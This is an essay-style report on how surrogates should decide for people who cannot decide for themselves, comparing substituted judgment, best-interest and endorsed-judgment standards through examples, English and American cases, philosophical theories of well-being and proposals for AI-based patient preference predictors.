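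Marchegiani's dilemma works best when the evidence is either a clear statement or nothing at all. Ruth's case falls in between. She accepted chemotherapy, worked hard at rehabilitation and later turned down physiotherapy, and none of this settles whether she would want the operation. Software could find every relevant message, but her son would still have to infer a choice from them, and relatives often get that inference wrong. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives some reason to think a model could help. A small neural network fitted to 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney predicted that person's other decisions correctly 76% to 82% of the time, depending on the setting. The personal evidence was therefore useful even though it didn't state the answer. Language models given the same 20 examples in a prompt barely improved, so the benefit depends heavily on the method.

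The "unhelpful" half of the dilemma depends on Marchegiani's second aim. If the agent only wants to choose what the patient would have chosen, a prediction from other people's answers is helpful whenever it is accurate enough. She accepts that whether a predictor can be accurate without direct evidence is an empirical question, but thinks it would have to be significantly more accurate than her retrieval tool to make up for being harder to check. Whether a correct prediction based on the wrong kind of evidence respects a patient's autonomy is a separate dispute.

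### Are the tests measuring the right thing?

All these scores treat the patient's questionnaire answer as correct. *Surrogates have not been shown to make inaccurate substituted judgments* (Broström and Johansson, 2009) rejects the usual conclusion from the research, and the tests may be measuring the wrong thing. Suppose Ruth, at 70 and in good health, ticked "no" to major surgery on a clinic form after a minute's thought. Her son predicts "yes" because he imagines her rested, properly informed and talking to the surgeon. Researchers would mark him wrong. But if that is the right way to imagine her, he may have made the correct substituted judgment, and a son who matched the form may have made a mistake.

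This objection leaves relatives' accuracy unknown wherever a patient's answer would vary with the conditions. Where the answer wouldn't vary, as with a Jehovah's Witness who always refuses blood, the form is good evidence, and a prediction that doesn't match it is wrong. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing predictions with what these people want shortly before they lose it and, if they recover, afterwards. This would test predictions against something closer to the patient's last competent outlook, though it still wouldn't show what the patient would choose under ideal conditions.

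Some relatives may also predict the patient's choice wrongly because they are trying to decide what is best for the patient. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review in which accuracy improved when researchers specifically told family members to use substituted judgment. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of using a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Differences in attitude to risk may explain other errors, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*.

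A predictor can also be tested against a different standard from the one its designers intend it to meet. Earp and colleagues want theirs to find the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have refused it out of a fear of needles. That is endorsed judgment in this report's terms. But a test that scores the predictor against patients' stated choices would count the refusal as the correct prediction.

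### What the errors count against

Johansson and Broström (2014), in *Empirical Fallacies in the Debate on Substituted Judgment*, consider three objections based on empirical research and conclude that none is a reason to abandon the standard. They are right about the accuracy objection, at least, because a standard can be correct even if relatives are bad at meeting it. Besides showing that relatives predict poorly, a critic would have to show that they would do better by aiming at something else, or that a standard is no good unless ordinary families can meet it.

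The errors weaken one common argument for letting families decide, which is that they know what the patient would choose. Shalowitz and colleagues accept that there may be other reasons to let families decide, such as the patient wanting them to. The errors also give an agent reason to be cautious about acting on a weak prediction. If Ruth's son thinks it only slightly more likely than not that she would refuse, and the surgeon can safely wait two days, her son should probably wait before deciding.

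Switching to the best-interest standard wouldn't remove the problem. Doctors can estimate Ruth's chance of survival and how much pain she will have, but someone must still judge how good her life would be for her afterwards. In one study in the dementia review, which covered 235 pairs, surrogates predicted less accurately when they and the patient disagreed about quality of life in the imagined illness. A relative who misjudges how Ruth would experience life in a wheelchair could be wrong about both her interests and her choice.

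Endorsed judgment needs evidence about values, and relatives make mistakes about those too. In another study in that review, which covered 267 pairs of patients and surrogates, surrogates generally knew which values were important to the patient but underestimated the importance of 16 out of 24. Such errors matter when values conflict. Ruth's son may know that she cares about both independence and avoiding pain, but not how much pain she would accept to live at home. Surrogates were also poor at predicting the story patients would tell about their own lives, which might otherwise have helped to settle such conflicts.

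Earp and colleagues say that the difficulty comes with incapacity itself and that no choice of standard can eliminate it. Substituted judgment has been easier to test because researchers can ask people what they would choose. They have no comparable way to check what would be best for someone, or what that person would endorse after long reflection. The other two standards may look more reliable partly because their errors are harder to count.

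## Best interests: what is good for the person

The best-interest standard requires an agent to choose whatever is best for the principal. Even if Ben's friend knew everything about Ben's finances, feelings and family, and could therefore tell what each use of the £10,000 would do to his life, the friend would still have to judge which of the resulting lives is better for him. That judgment depends on a theory of well-being, an account of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort these theories into hedonist, desire-based and objective-list theories, and the choice between them can change where the money goes.

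### What would be good for Ben?

On a hedonist theory, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. The tournament would give Ben an exciting evening, probably followed by some days of regret. Paying off the card would spare him months of worry, but if he leaves his statements unopened and sleeps soundly, the debt will cause him little suffering until the card company starts calling. Paying his sister's course fees would please him when she qualifies, but if they lost touch and he never heard how the course went, he would miss most of that benefit.

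On a desire-based theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Ben presumably wants to play, to be out of debt and to see his sister qualify, so the friend has to know which desires count and for how much. Playing poker may be best for Ben if all that matters is how strongly he wants to play tonight. It is a poor choice if the theory counts desires across his whole life, because the urge to play passes in an evening and he regrets playing every time. Some desire theorists count only what a person would want if well informed and thinking clearly, which probably favours paying the fees.

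A desire can also come true without the person knowing it. On most desire-based theories, Ben's sister's success is good for him even if he never hears about it. Andersson and Johansson describe this as a dispute over the "experience requirement", roughly the claim that nothing can be good or bad for people unless they experience it. They say that both positions have intuitive support, and that nobody can conclusively measure and compare that support.

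Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Their lists commonly include health, knowledge and friendship. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held a related view, which Andersson and Johansson summarise. He distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure of listening to music, from critical interests, which include close relationships, real achievements and integrity. He thought that only critical interests make a life genuinely better, and that people can be wrong about what theirs are. Money is not usually on such a list, so paying off the card would come first only if the debt threatened something that is, such as Ben's health. The fees support a close relationship directly.

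The theories disagree more sharply if Ben has stopped caring about his sister. A desire theorist has no reason to pay her fees, and a hedonist has one only if the two are likely to make up and enjoy each other's company. An objective-list theorist could still think Ben would be better off with a sister in his life. If the friend acted on that view, he would be spending Ben's money to improve Ben's life in a way that means nothing to Ben.

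### How close desires bring it to the other standards

*Proxy consent to clinical research participation* warns that the best-interest standard would become the same as substituted judgment if a person's interests were nothing more than their preferences. The two standards would then be close, but they could still differ because people can choose badly by the measure of their own desires. Suppose Ben enters tournaments because he believes he is winning overall, but his bank statements show that he is £6,000 down on the year. He wants to come out ahead, and entering another tournament tonight will probably leave him further behind. A friend deciding for him would keep him out if the aim were to satisfy that desire, but would enter him under substituted judgment, which imagines Ben choosing with his usual beliefs.

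Correcting Ben's mistakes brings the standard closer to endorsed judgment, but the two still differ when people value something other than their own good. Ben might stand behind paying his sister's fees even if it left him worse off. That is enough reason to pay under endorsed judgment, but the best-interest standard also requires the payment to be good for Ben. A desire theorist who counts every desire can say that it is good for him because he wants it, but then nobody could knowingly sacrifice their own good for someone else. That is hard to believe of a woman who gives a stranger a kidney. Counting only people's desires about their own lives avoids this problem. Paying the fees then benefits Ben to the extent that being a brother who helps is part of the life he wants for himself.

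### The reasonable person and the particular person

Generic best-interest judgments avoid most of these difficulties. A reasonable person with £10,000 and a large card debt would pay off the card, and the friend can work that out knowing almost nothing about Ben. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the generic reading took hold because courts and doctors mainly used the standard when they knew little or nothing about the patient's own values. English courts once used a test that considered the patient even less, leaving them out almost entirely and comparing doctors with other doctors. As Andersson and Johansson recount, treatment could count as being in a patient's best interests if it followed a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men".

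The individual version is about what is good for this particular person. It doesn't depend on a desire-based theory of well-being. A hedonist who decides for Ben has to find out what he enjoys, and an objective-list theorist may think that losing a finger is worse for a violinist than for a singer. The generic version is easier for an outsider to check, which matters when the agent is a stranger or has something to gain. But it leaves out Ben's sister, and his friend knows that she matters to what is good for him.

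### The English statute and cases

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires anyone deciding for an adult who lacks capacity in England and Wales to act in that person's best interests. Ben has capacity, so this test would not govern tonight's decision. The official notes, *Mental Capacity Act 2005, Commentary on Sections*, explain that the Act does not define "best interests" because it covers so many kinds of decisions. Section 4 provides a checklist instead. The decision-maker must consider all the relevant circumstances, including whether and when the person is likely to regain capacity. The decision-maker must also consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would probably influence the person if they had capacity, and anything else the person would be likely to consider. As far as practicable, the decision-maker must involve the person and consult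 carers and relatives.

Section 4 doesn't rank or weight these factors, and its wording had not been amended as of 23 July 2026. Outside court, someone who has followed the steps complies with the section if they reasonably believe their decision is in the person's best interests. Two conscientious relatives could therefore reach opposite decisions and both act lawfully.

The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). David James entered hospital in May 2012, acquired an infection and was put on a ventilator. After a stroke and further infections he lacked capacity, though he seemed to recognise his family and enjoy their visits. The hospital wanted permission to withhold painful treatments, such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation, if he got worse. His family believed he still took pleasure in his life and would want it to go on.

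The trial judge sided with the family. The Court of Appeal reversed, holding that treatment offered a prospect of "recovery" only if it could restore enough health to avert imminent death, and that James's wishes should be judged by what a reasonable patient would think. The Supreme Court rejected both points, holding that recovery meant returning to a quality of life that James himself would regard as worthwhile, and that the wishes that mattered were his own. It still agreed with the Court of Appeal's result, because by then his condition had become much worse.

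The judgment made the individual version of the standard central to English law without turning it into substituted judgment. In a passage quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust (Respondent) v James (Appellant)* (2013), Lady Hale wrote that the test is meant to consider matters from the patient's point of view, but that the patient's wishes need not prevail. Patients with capacity can't insist on a treatment that their doctors consider inappropriate, and neither can a court deciding on a patient's behalf.

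Two years later, *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (Jackson, 2015) made it clearer how much weight a person's wishes can carry. The judge had to decide whether surgeons could amputate a 73-year-old man's foot against his will. Mr B had had paranoid schizophrenia since his twenties and heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. His foot was so badly infected that he would probably die within days or weeks without surgery. If surgeons operated, he might live for about three years. The hospital argued that his refusal deserved very little weight because it was bound up with the illness that had caused his incapacity. The Official Solicitor, who represented Mr B, disagreed about the weight but also narrowly favoured operating.

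Jackson spent over an hour with Mr B in hospital and then refused permission. He held that there is "no theoretical limit" to how much or how little weight a person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values may carry, and that it would be wrong to discount them automatically because the person lacks capacity. Mr B's refusal was partly evidence about his future well-being. Staff would have had to sedate him to overcome his resistance, he would probably have ended up in the kind of nursing home he dreaded, and the missing foot would have constantly reminded him that people had ignored him. A hedonist could accept these reasons, but not Jackson's further concern for Mr B's independence and dignity in their own right.

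The best-interest standard also let the judge, Jackson, decide for Mr B as he was. Under substituted judgment, the judge would have had to work out what Mr B would have chosen with capacity, which meant imagining him without some of the beliefs he had lived by for decades. Jackson thought this made no more sense than imagining "an unmusical Mozart".

Values can carry more weight than a person's past remarks. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The Court of Protection, medical treatment, and challenges to received wisdom* (2026) reports a judgment about RFA, a tube-fed 60-year-old woman with severely reduced consciousness. She had loved art and devoted herself to her family. Five years after losing capacity, she still recognised her husband and daughter, enjoyed music and seemed free of pain. The judge, McKendrick, ruled "by a fine margin" that feeding should continue, because her life still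 held some of what she had valued. He doubted that relatives' memories could show she had wanted to live in such a condition, which she could hardly have foreseen. Even a clear past wish to live that way might carry limited weight, he said, since being remembered as a "fighter" is very different from being content to endure total dependence.

Solicitors Journal's *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier* describes a 2026 appeal in which a hospital tried to classify ending a man's dialysis as a purely clinical decision. The Court of Appeal held that the Act requires a best-interest assessment for every treatment decision for an adult without capacity, although a court still can't compel doctors to give treatment they consider inappropriate.

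Giving away Ben's money would be harder. If he lost capacity and his friend held a lasting power of attorney, the Act would allow the friend to make only gifts of a reasonable size, either on customary occasions such as birthdays and weddings or to charities Ben might have supported. The course fees would probably need a court's approval. A court could give it because, as *Patient Narrative* notes, Mr Justice Morgan held in a 2010 case that altruistic wishes can count in deciding a person's "best interests" even if they do not serve that person's own interests in any way.

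### American practice

American courts usually follow a patient's earlier instruction if there is one. If there isn't, they try substituted judgment, and they turn to best interests only when they don't know enough about the patient's wishes and values. Johnson and Cerminara, in *Best Interests and Decisions to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Treatment*, argue that this order often fails in practice for conscious patients, because judges demand proof that hardly anyone could supply.

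Robert Wendland was in a minimally conscious state after an accident and had repeatedly pulled out his feeding tube. Days before the accident, while discussing his father-in-law's slow death, he had told his wife, "Don't let that happen to me. Just let me go." A California judge strongly suspected that Wendland would have wanted to die but found the evidence not explicit enough, and the tube stayed in. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled similarly about Michael Martin, who had told his wife after watching films about helpless patients never to let him exist like that. Neither man had described exactly the condition he ended up in.

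In *W v M*, an English case decided before *Aintree*, a judge kept a minimally conscious woman alive despite her family's evidence that she had often said she wouldn't want to live in complete dependence. Courts with very different official standards therefore reached much the same result. Johnson and Cerminara propose that agents draw reasonable inferences from everything they know about a patient, and use best interests only when the patient's views can't be known. This would have helped Wendland's wife, but it would help less with Mr B, because the strongest evidence in his case was what he wanted at the time, when he lacked capacity.

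### People who never had capacity

For people who have never had capacity, the best-interest standard is usually the only one available, and which version the agent uses matters a great deal. McCarthy and Howard, in *Supported Decision-Making*, criticise a 2007 American appeal decision, *Doe v. District of Columbia*, about surgery for people with intellectual disabilities. The patients had expressed clear wishes, but the court treated these as irrelevant because the patients had never had capacity. It required only a good-faith belief about their best interests.

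The best-interest standard can take account of the person's own attitudes and wishes. McCarthy and Howard call a person's stable attitudes, such as love for particular people or a wish to live independently, an "evaluative perspective". On any plausible theory of well-being, these attitudes affect what is good for the person. England's Mental Capacity Act requires decision-makers to consider present wishes whether or not the person ever had capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that theorists of well-being usually have an adult with ordinary abilities in mind, so their theories may need adjusting for someone who, for example, can feel comfort but can't form desires.

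Andersson and Johansson want to extend substituted judgment to some of these people, including premature babies who will gain capacity if they survive. They first ask how anyone can have interests while unconscious. Dworkin's view implies that an unconscious woman has critical interests through her connection to her earlier self, but they don't think this explains how she can have them now. They prefer the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins's principle that something can be intrinsically good for a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she were aware of it. Hawkins adds that the person must experience it at some point.

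They argue that if an unconscious woman can have interests because of how she would respond, she can also have "dispositional choices", the choices she would make if she were conscious and capable. Neither requires her to have been conscious before. Past decisions are only evidence of someone's dispositional choices, so a newborn can have such choices too.

Their principle has the awkward consequence that killing an unconscious patient painlessly doesn't seem to harm her interests, because she never experiences the loss. They reply that killing her could still violate her rights, and that philosophers disagree about how death harms anyone.

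Moving from a baby's responses to her choices is a bigger problem. A premature baby already calms down when someone holds her, so the claim that being held would comfort her rests on a fact about her now. But a choice about intensive care would depend on adult values she doesn't have, and those will depend on her upbringing and perhaps on the treatment itself. Andersson and Johansson imagine an agent who justifies ending treatment for a baby with Down's syndrome, chronic pain and severe disabilities by saying she would choose not to live such a life. Another agent could say with equal confidence that she would choose to live. Each would be inferring her choice from a view about what is good for her. Andersson and Johansson also recommend asking what the patient would choose as a reminder to take her perspective. It could be useful for that, but it could also make the agent's opinion sound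 like hers.

### Whose values?

The same worry applies to best interests generally. Johnson and Cerminara quote the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope, who calls the standard "seemingly objective" but thinks the surrogate's own values and attitudes inevitably affect how it is applied. Many people in chronic pain find their lives worth living and others don't, so an agent who knows only how much pain a patient has must use their own values to judge whether the patient's life is worth living. A friend who hates debt will think it obvious that Ben needs the card paid off. Well-meaning parents face the problem too. McCarthy and Howard quote Kristina Chew, whose autistic son Charlie speaks very little, on the temptation to replace autistic people's voices with one's own.

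Disability campaigners have turned this worry into a demand for legal reform. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that, for adults, a "best interpretation of will and preferences" must replace best-interest decisions when nobody can establish what the person wants, even after significant efforts. Unlike in substituted judgment, the agent interprets what the actual person wants and cares about, and doesn't have to imagine them without their disability. Under this test, Mr B would clearly not have had the operation.

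In 2015 the Law Commission, which advises on English law reform, made a milder proposal that courts should treat a person's wishes as decisive unless there was good reason not to. Jackson rejected the idea in Mr B's case. He thought lawyers would argue about what counted as a good reason, and that applying the existing Act properly gave people all the protection they needed. Series (2016), in *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions*, emphasises the significant weight Jackson gave to Mr B's wishes, which makes the case a good example of how much wishes can count under the existing test.

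Mr B's case is also unusually favourable, because the judge came to his bedside and overruled both legal teams. Tired relatives and busy staff make the decisions for most people without capacity. Jackson is right that a presumption in favour of the person's wishes wouldn't produce certainty, but it would at least put the burden on those relatives and staff to explain why they were going against them.

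Defenders of best interests have a stronger reply in cases where a person's will and preferences are absent or conflict. A newborn has no will about intensive care for anyone to interpret. An adult's preferences may conflict, and an agent who must choose between them needs some way to tell which matter more. The agent's own values can also affect how they interpret the person's behavior. When Charlie turns away from a doctor, his mother might read it as refusal, fear or boredom.

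McCarthy and Howard respond with safeguards, starting with having the patient and a trusted helper reach decisions together. The helper must be able to justify each decision publicly in terms of the patient's perspective, and doctors and social workers can challenge the helper's interpretation of that perspective. The patient must also have real chances to object to the decision or to the helper. Similar checks would improve best-interest decisions, because an agent who has to explain to others why something is good for Charlie will find it harder to pass off a personal preference as Charlie's. These checks work less well for someone who can't show disagreement in a way that others recognise.

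### Predictors for best-interest decisions

*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests using preference predictors to support best-interest decisions. Critics object that predictors rely on impersonal information about other people. Weissglass and colleagues argue that even if a very strong form of this objection succeeds, predictors could still make best-interest decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent. They note that such decisions are common in intensive care, and they call this use of predictors a "safe harbour" in which developers could improve the technology with relatively little controversy.

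This is a good answer to the complaint that the evidence is impersonal. If an unconscious man arrives with no relatives and no records, doctors have to rely on what they know about other people anyway, and a survey of thousands of patients is probably a better guide than one doctor's impressions. They can use the prediction without claiming that it expresses his own values.

A tool that predicts what people prefer does not directly measure what is good for them. On a desire-based theory, what people prefer and what is good for them are closely related. A hedonist would want to know how patients feel after each treatment, and an objective-list theorist would want to know what they can still do. If healthy people underestimate how good life in a wheelchair can be, a predictor trained on their answers will repeat the mistake for every patient, and its consistency will make the mistake harder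 to notice. Developers could check for this by comparing the predictions with how survivors of intensive care rate their lives a year later, but they would learn nothing about the patients who died after doctors withdrew treatment.

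## Endorsed judgment: what the person stands behind

Ben wants to play poker tonight and wishes he didn't want to. Under endorsed judgment, his friend has to treat these two attitudes differently. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of the difference. In a 1971 essay, reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson 1982), he calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or lack some desire a second-order desire.

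People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving, to understand them better, but does not want to take the drug. Ben, by contrast, wants his concern for his sister, rather than his taste for poker, to guide how he spends money. He has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a desire about which of his desires should lead him to act.

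Frankfurt's main examples are addicts with the same irresistible craving. One hates his addiction and always fights it, but always loses. He sides with his desire to stay off the drug, so it makes sense for him to say that the force driving him to take it isn't his own. Another is delighted to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it faded. A third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also feel torn between taking the drug and refusing it, but doesn't care which desire he acts on.

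Frankfurt was writing about free will, not surrogates, but his cases are easy to adapt. Suppose three gamblers can't be reached tonight, and all would enter the tournament if they could. Under substituted judgment, their agents enter all three. Under endorsed judgment, the agents enter the man who is glad to be a gambler but not Ben. The third man has never cared which of his desires he acts on, so his agent has no endorsement to follow. Much of ordinary life is like this. Someone who takes sugar in her tea has probably neither approved of the taste nor disowned it. An agent making her tea should obviously add the sugar, but only because she likes it.

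### Actual and idealised endorsement

Actual endorsement is approval the principal has given to a value, desire or way of life. Ben has often told his friend, calmly and without prompting, that he wants to see his sister through college. Idealised endorsement is approval the principal would give with better information and more reflection than they ever had. Suppose Ben would conclude, after a month's thought and some frank talks with his sister, that paying her way keeps her dependent on him and that she should take out a loan instead. The friend, deciding for Ben, would pay the fees under actual endorsement but not under idealised endorsement.

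Endorsed judgment has two versions. In one, the agent serves the values the person actually approved of. In the other, called idealised endorsement, the agent serves the values the person would approve of after some process of reflection. In both, the agent should use the best facts available. If the college has cancelled the course, a friend who follows Ben's actual values won't send it the money, because that wouldn't help his sister. Idealised endorsement goes further, because it lets new information and reflection change Ben's aims as well as the means of achieving them.

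The two versions also require different evidence. V(P) is a fact about the past, so there may be letters or witnesses that support it. V(P, R) is a counterfactual, like the choice in substituted judgment, and depends on R much as that choice depends on K.

### The patient who avoided needles

Phillips and Wendler base their "endorsed life" account on what the patient actually endorsed. The surrogate chooses the option that best promotes the life the patient valued when last competent, including the effect the patient wanted to have on other people. They accept predicting the patient's choice as a rule of thumb, except when that choice would conflict with the patient's values. For example, a man who regularly misunderstood risks would probably misunderstand the risks in this decision too, and they think making the same mistake on his behalf does not respect his autonomy.

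Their most useful example is a woman who avoided needles all her life and now needs intravenous antibiotics, which she would refuse if she could decide. She may have held a religious view that invasive procedures intrude on something sacred. In that case she valued a life without injections, and her surrogate has a strong moral reason to refuse the drip. Or she may have had a fear of needles that she regretted and thought baseless but could never overcome. Then her past refusals give the surrogate no reason to refuse now. A perfect predictor of her choices would predict refusal in both cases, so the example separates endorsed judgment from substituted judgment.

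Her regret only removes a reason against the drip. A reason for it has to come from something else she cared about, such as staying alive to see her grandchildren. This matters for the many people who fit neither description, such as a woman who hates injections, thinks that sensible and has never wished to be different. If tablets would probably clear the infection, her dislike is a good reason to try them first. If only the drip can save her, her surrogate has to consider how much she would have given up to avoid a needle, and most people would not give up their lives.

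Phillips and Wendler limit the account to patients who can't express a view or don't object. This limit is important because a confused and frightened woman, unlike an unconscious one, will notice the needle, and having once regretted her fear won't make it less terrifying when nurses hold her down.

They also give priority to any instructions the patient left while competent, but it can be unclear whether a refusal was meant as a lasting instruction. Suppose the woman refuses the drip at three o'clock, because of the fear she regrets, and loses consciousness at five. If she meant her refusal to last, her doctors must follow it. If she was only refusing for the moment, her surrogate can accept the drip, which means the doctors can get around her refusal by waiting until she loses consciousness. Her general regret about her fear of needles doesn't show which she meant. A competent refusal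 counts even if the person isn't proud of it, so the surrogate has to consider what she said at three o'clock and what she understood would happen next.

The account also differs from the best-interest standard. Phillips and Wendler compare it with Sulmasy and Snyder's "substituted interests" model, in which the surrogate aims at the patient's good and treats the patient's values as part of that good. If a Jehovah's Witness wanted very much to live without ever receiving blood, a surrogate following the substituted interests model may still have to weigh the harm of a transfusion against the years of life it would add, and could accept blood for him at 25 but refuse it at 80. On the endorsed life account, his age makes no difference because he endorsed a life without transfusions.

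*Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making* (Phillips and Wendler, 2015) answers two critics who doubt that the account changes much. Ho Mun Chan thinks it isn't significantly different from the usual reading of substituted judgment. Rebecca Dresser, in *Substituted judgment in real life* (2015), expects most surrogates and clinicians to respond to roughly the same concerns whichever reading they officially follow. She may well be right about most families. Few daughters would let their mother die of an infection because of a phobia she was ashamed of, even if the hospital told them to imagine what she would choose. But that suggests that many families already use endorsed judgment when the standards conflict, and one study that Phillips and Wendler cite found surrogates describing their task as honouring the patient's values.

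### The life someone led

The philosopher Daniel Brudney also rejects the aim of matching the patient's choice, but he thinks the surrogate should continue the life the patient actually led, with as little break as possible between that life and what happens now. He calls this authenticity. He gives it less weight than a competent person's own decision, partly because a life can be authentic and still rest on false beliefs or poor reasoning. The patient's best interests, or the family's, can therefore outweigh authenticity.

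Phillips and Wendler reply with the case of a man who loved his family but became angry with them under the stress of medical decisions, and then decided without considering their interests. Afterwards he always regretted it, apologised, and said that their interests were very important to him and that he wished his anger didn't get the better of him. His surrogate will take the family's interests into account only by following the life he valued rather than continuing the life he led. Phillips and Wendler see little or no value in continuing to decide as he did in anger once he can no longer make the decisions himself.

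They are right about the man, but the contrast is a little too simple, because his apologies were also part of the life he led. A surrogate who wants to continue that life has to choose between his anger and his remorse, and it is hard to see how to do that without considering which he approved of.

Brudney's more recent work allows for this. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, describe four measures he now uses to decide how much a patient's hypothetical choice should count. Two concern how coherent the patient's life is, over time and at any one time. The other two are how far the patient affirmed their values on reflection and how committed they were to them. A lifelong, devout Jehovah's Witness scores highly on all four, so the fact that he would refuse blood is nearly decisive. A recent convert who isn't very devout and has belonged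 to several other faiths would also refuse, but his refusal might count for much less. By the same measures, the angry man's decisions would presumably count for little, because he never affirmed them.

Treating endorsement as a matter of degree is better than treating it as a simple yes or no, since people stand behind some values much more firmly than others. But it also gives the surrogate more room for error. For example, relatives who dislike the convert's new religion will find it easy to conclude that he wasn't really committed.

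### Asking an ideal adviser

A decision-maker can't rely on what the principal actually endorsed if the principal never considered the question, or considered it while badly misinformed. Philosophers who want to go beyond actual endorsement often imagine a better-informed version of the person. In a 1986 essay included in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton, 2003), Peter Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full knowledge of A's own body, mind, history and circumstances, and faultless reasoning from ends to means. The result is an adviser, A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position.

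Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller in a foreign country who feels wretched and longs for a tall glass of milk. He is also dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make things worse because it is hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that clear fluids would help quickly, however unappealing Lonnie would find them, so he would want Lonnie to want them.

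The adviser's own desires don't matter. Lonnie-Plus isn't thirsty, and with his knowledge of physics he might prefer to spend the afternoon on a problem Lonnie couldn't follow. But he is advising someone with Lonnie's stomach, tastes and limitations. Railton thinks such advice stays suitably connected to Lonnie's own motivation. If you became convinced that your fully informed self would want you not to want something, you would presumably feel that this counted against pursuing it, even if you still wanted it.

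Railton's theory is about what is good for a person, so the adviser's verdict belongs under the best-interest standard. An agent can use the same procedure for endorsed judgment by letting the adviser recommend things for reasons other than A's own good. The adviser then reports V(P, R), with R set to the most thorough reflection anyone can describe.

### Too many lives to compare

Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. They are appealing partly because they seem to solve the problem of comparing very different lives, since the adviser knows what each would be like and can rank them. Critics doubt that anyone could have all this knowledge at once.

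Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. In one of his examples, an adviser comparing all the first kisses you might have had would need to know what each would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone. After the first few, the adviser is no longer such a person. Other experiences also interfere with each other. Someone who vividly remembers a life of luxury can't easily appreciate a monk's contentment from within, and a monk may be unable to see the appeal of luxury. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do.

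Rosati also objects that the adviser may be a stranger. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Someone who had absorbed the details of every life Ruth might have lived would have Ruth's name and memories, but perhaps not her concerns, so it is unclear why Ruth or her son should give this person's opinion more weight than any other very knowledgeable outsider's. Rosati also thinks the procedure ties people too closely to their present motives, which may conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them. This seems right about Ben, whose wish to be a better brother is as much a fact about him as his taste for poker.

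These objections are serious for a general theory of well-being, but they matter less for surrogates' decisions. Ruth's son needs to know what his mother would think if she understood a few months of painful rehabilitation and the likely alternatives. Many people of 74 come to understand these things without becoming someone else, and he doesn't have to compare every life she could have led. The objections matter more when the idealisation is more ambitious. If an agent says that Ruth would give up her attachment to independence after seeing life from every point of view, her son can reasonably ask whether the resulting woman would still be his mother.

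### Why improve the person at all?

Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) sets out a more basic question from David Enoch's paper "Why Idealize?" (2005): if a person's desires make things good for them, why should anyone improve those desires first? People clean a watch and check its battery because there is a correct time and they want the watch to show it. If the watch's reading determined the time, they would have no such reason, since whatever it showed would be right. Enoch thinks the same applies to desires that make things good. And if we improve desires because informed people are better at finding out what is good, then something is already good independently of what they want, and the agent could aim at that directly.

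Sobel answers with the example of a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between spoonfuls, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order of the flavours. These steps help her react to the ice cream itself rather than to the toothpaste she used beforehand, and the testers can take them without any view about which flavour she ought to like. Similarly, Sobel argues, a desire based on a false picture of something is in a sense not a desire for that thing. Someone who thinks that a person's desires determine what is good for them therefore has a reason to give that person accurate information before consulting those desires.

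This is a good reply when the person lacks accurate information. If the woman who avoids needles thinks a drip leaves a steel needle in her arm for a week, her surrogate can discount the part of her refusal that rests on that mistake. But she might know exactly what a drip is and still be afraid. Sobel's argument gives no reason to imagine her braver, calmer or more devoted to her health, because those changes wouldn't give her a more accurate view of the drip.

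If she wished she could overcome her fear, the surrogate has a reason to leave it out, because she had already rejected it. So a surrogate seems justified in imagining changes to more than a person's information only when the person actually endorses those changes. An agent may imagine Ben free of his urge to gamble because Ben wants to be free of it, but should not do the same for the contented gambler.

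### Does every endorsement need another?

If Ben's desire to play doesn't count until he has approved of it, his approval might seem to need approving too. He might want to be moved by concern for his sister but wish he were less soft about her, and then wonder whether that wish is really his. Frankfurt accepts that this series has no theoretical limit, and says only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" stop people from continuing it. But he thinks a person can end it without being arbitrary, by committing himself decisively to a desire. The commitment then "resounds" through all the higher levels, and no further question about it remains open.

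Watson objects that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. Someone could be a wanton about these too, not caring which of them won. If a "decisive" commitment merely means that the person refuses to form any higher-order desires, stopping there is arbitrary. And if the commitment itself makes a desire the person's own, the levels are unnecessary.

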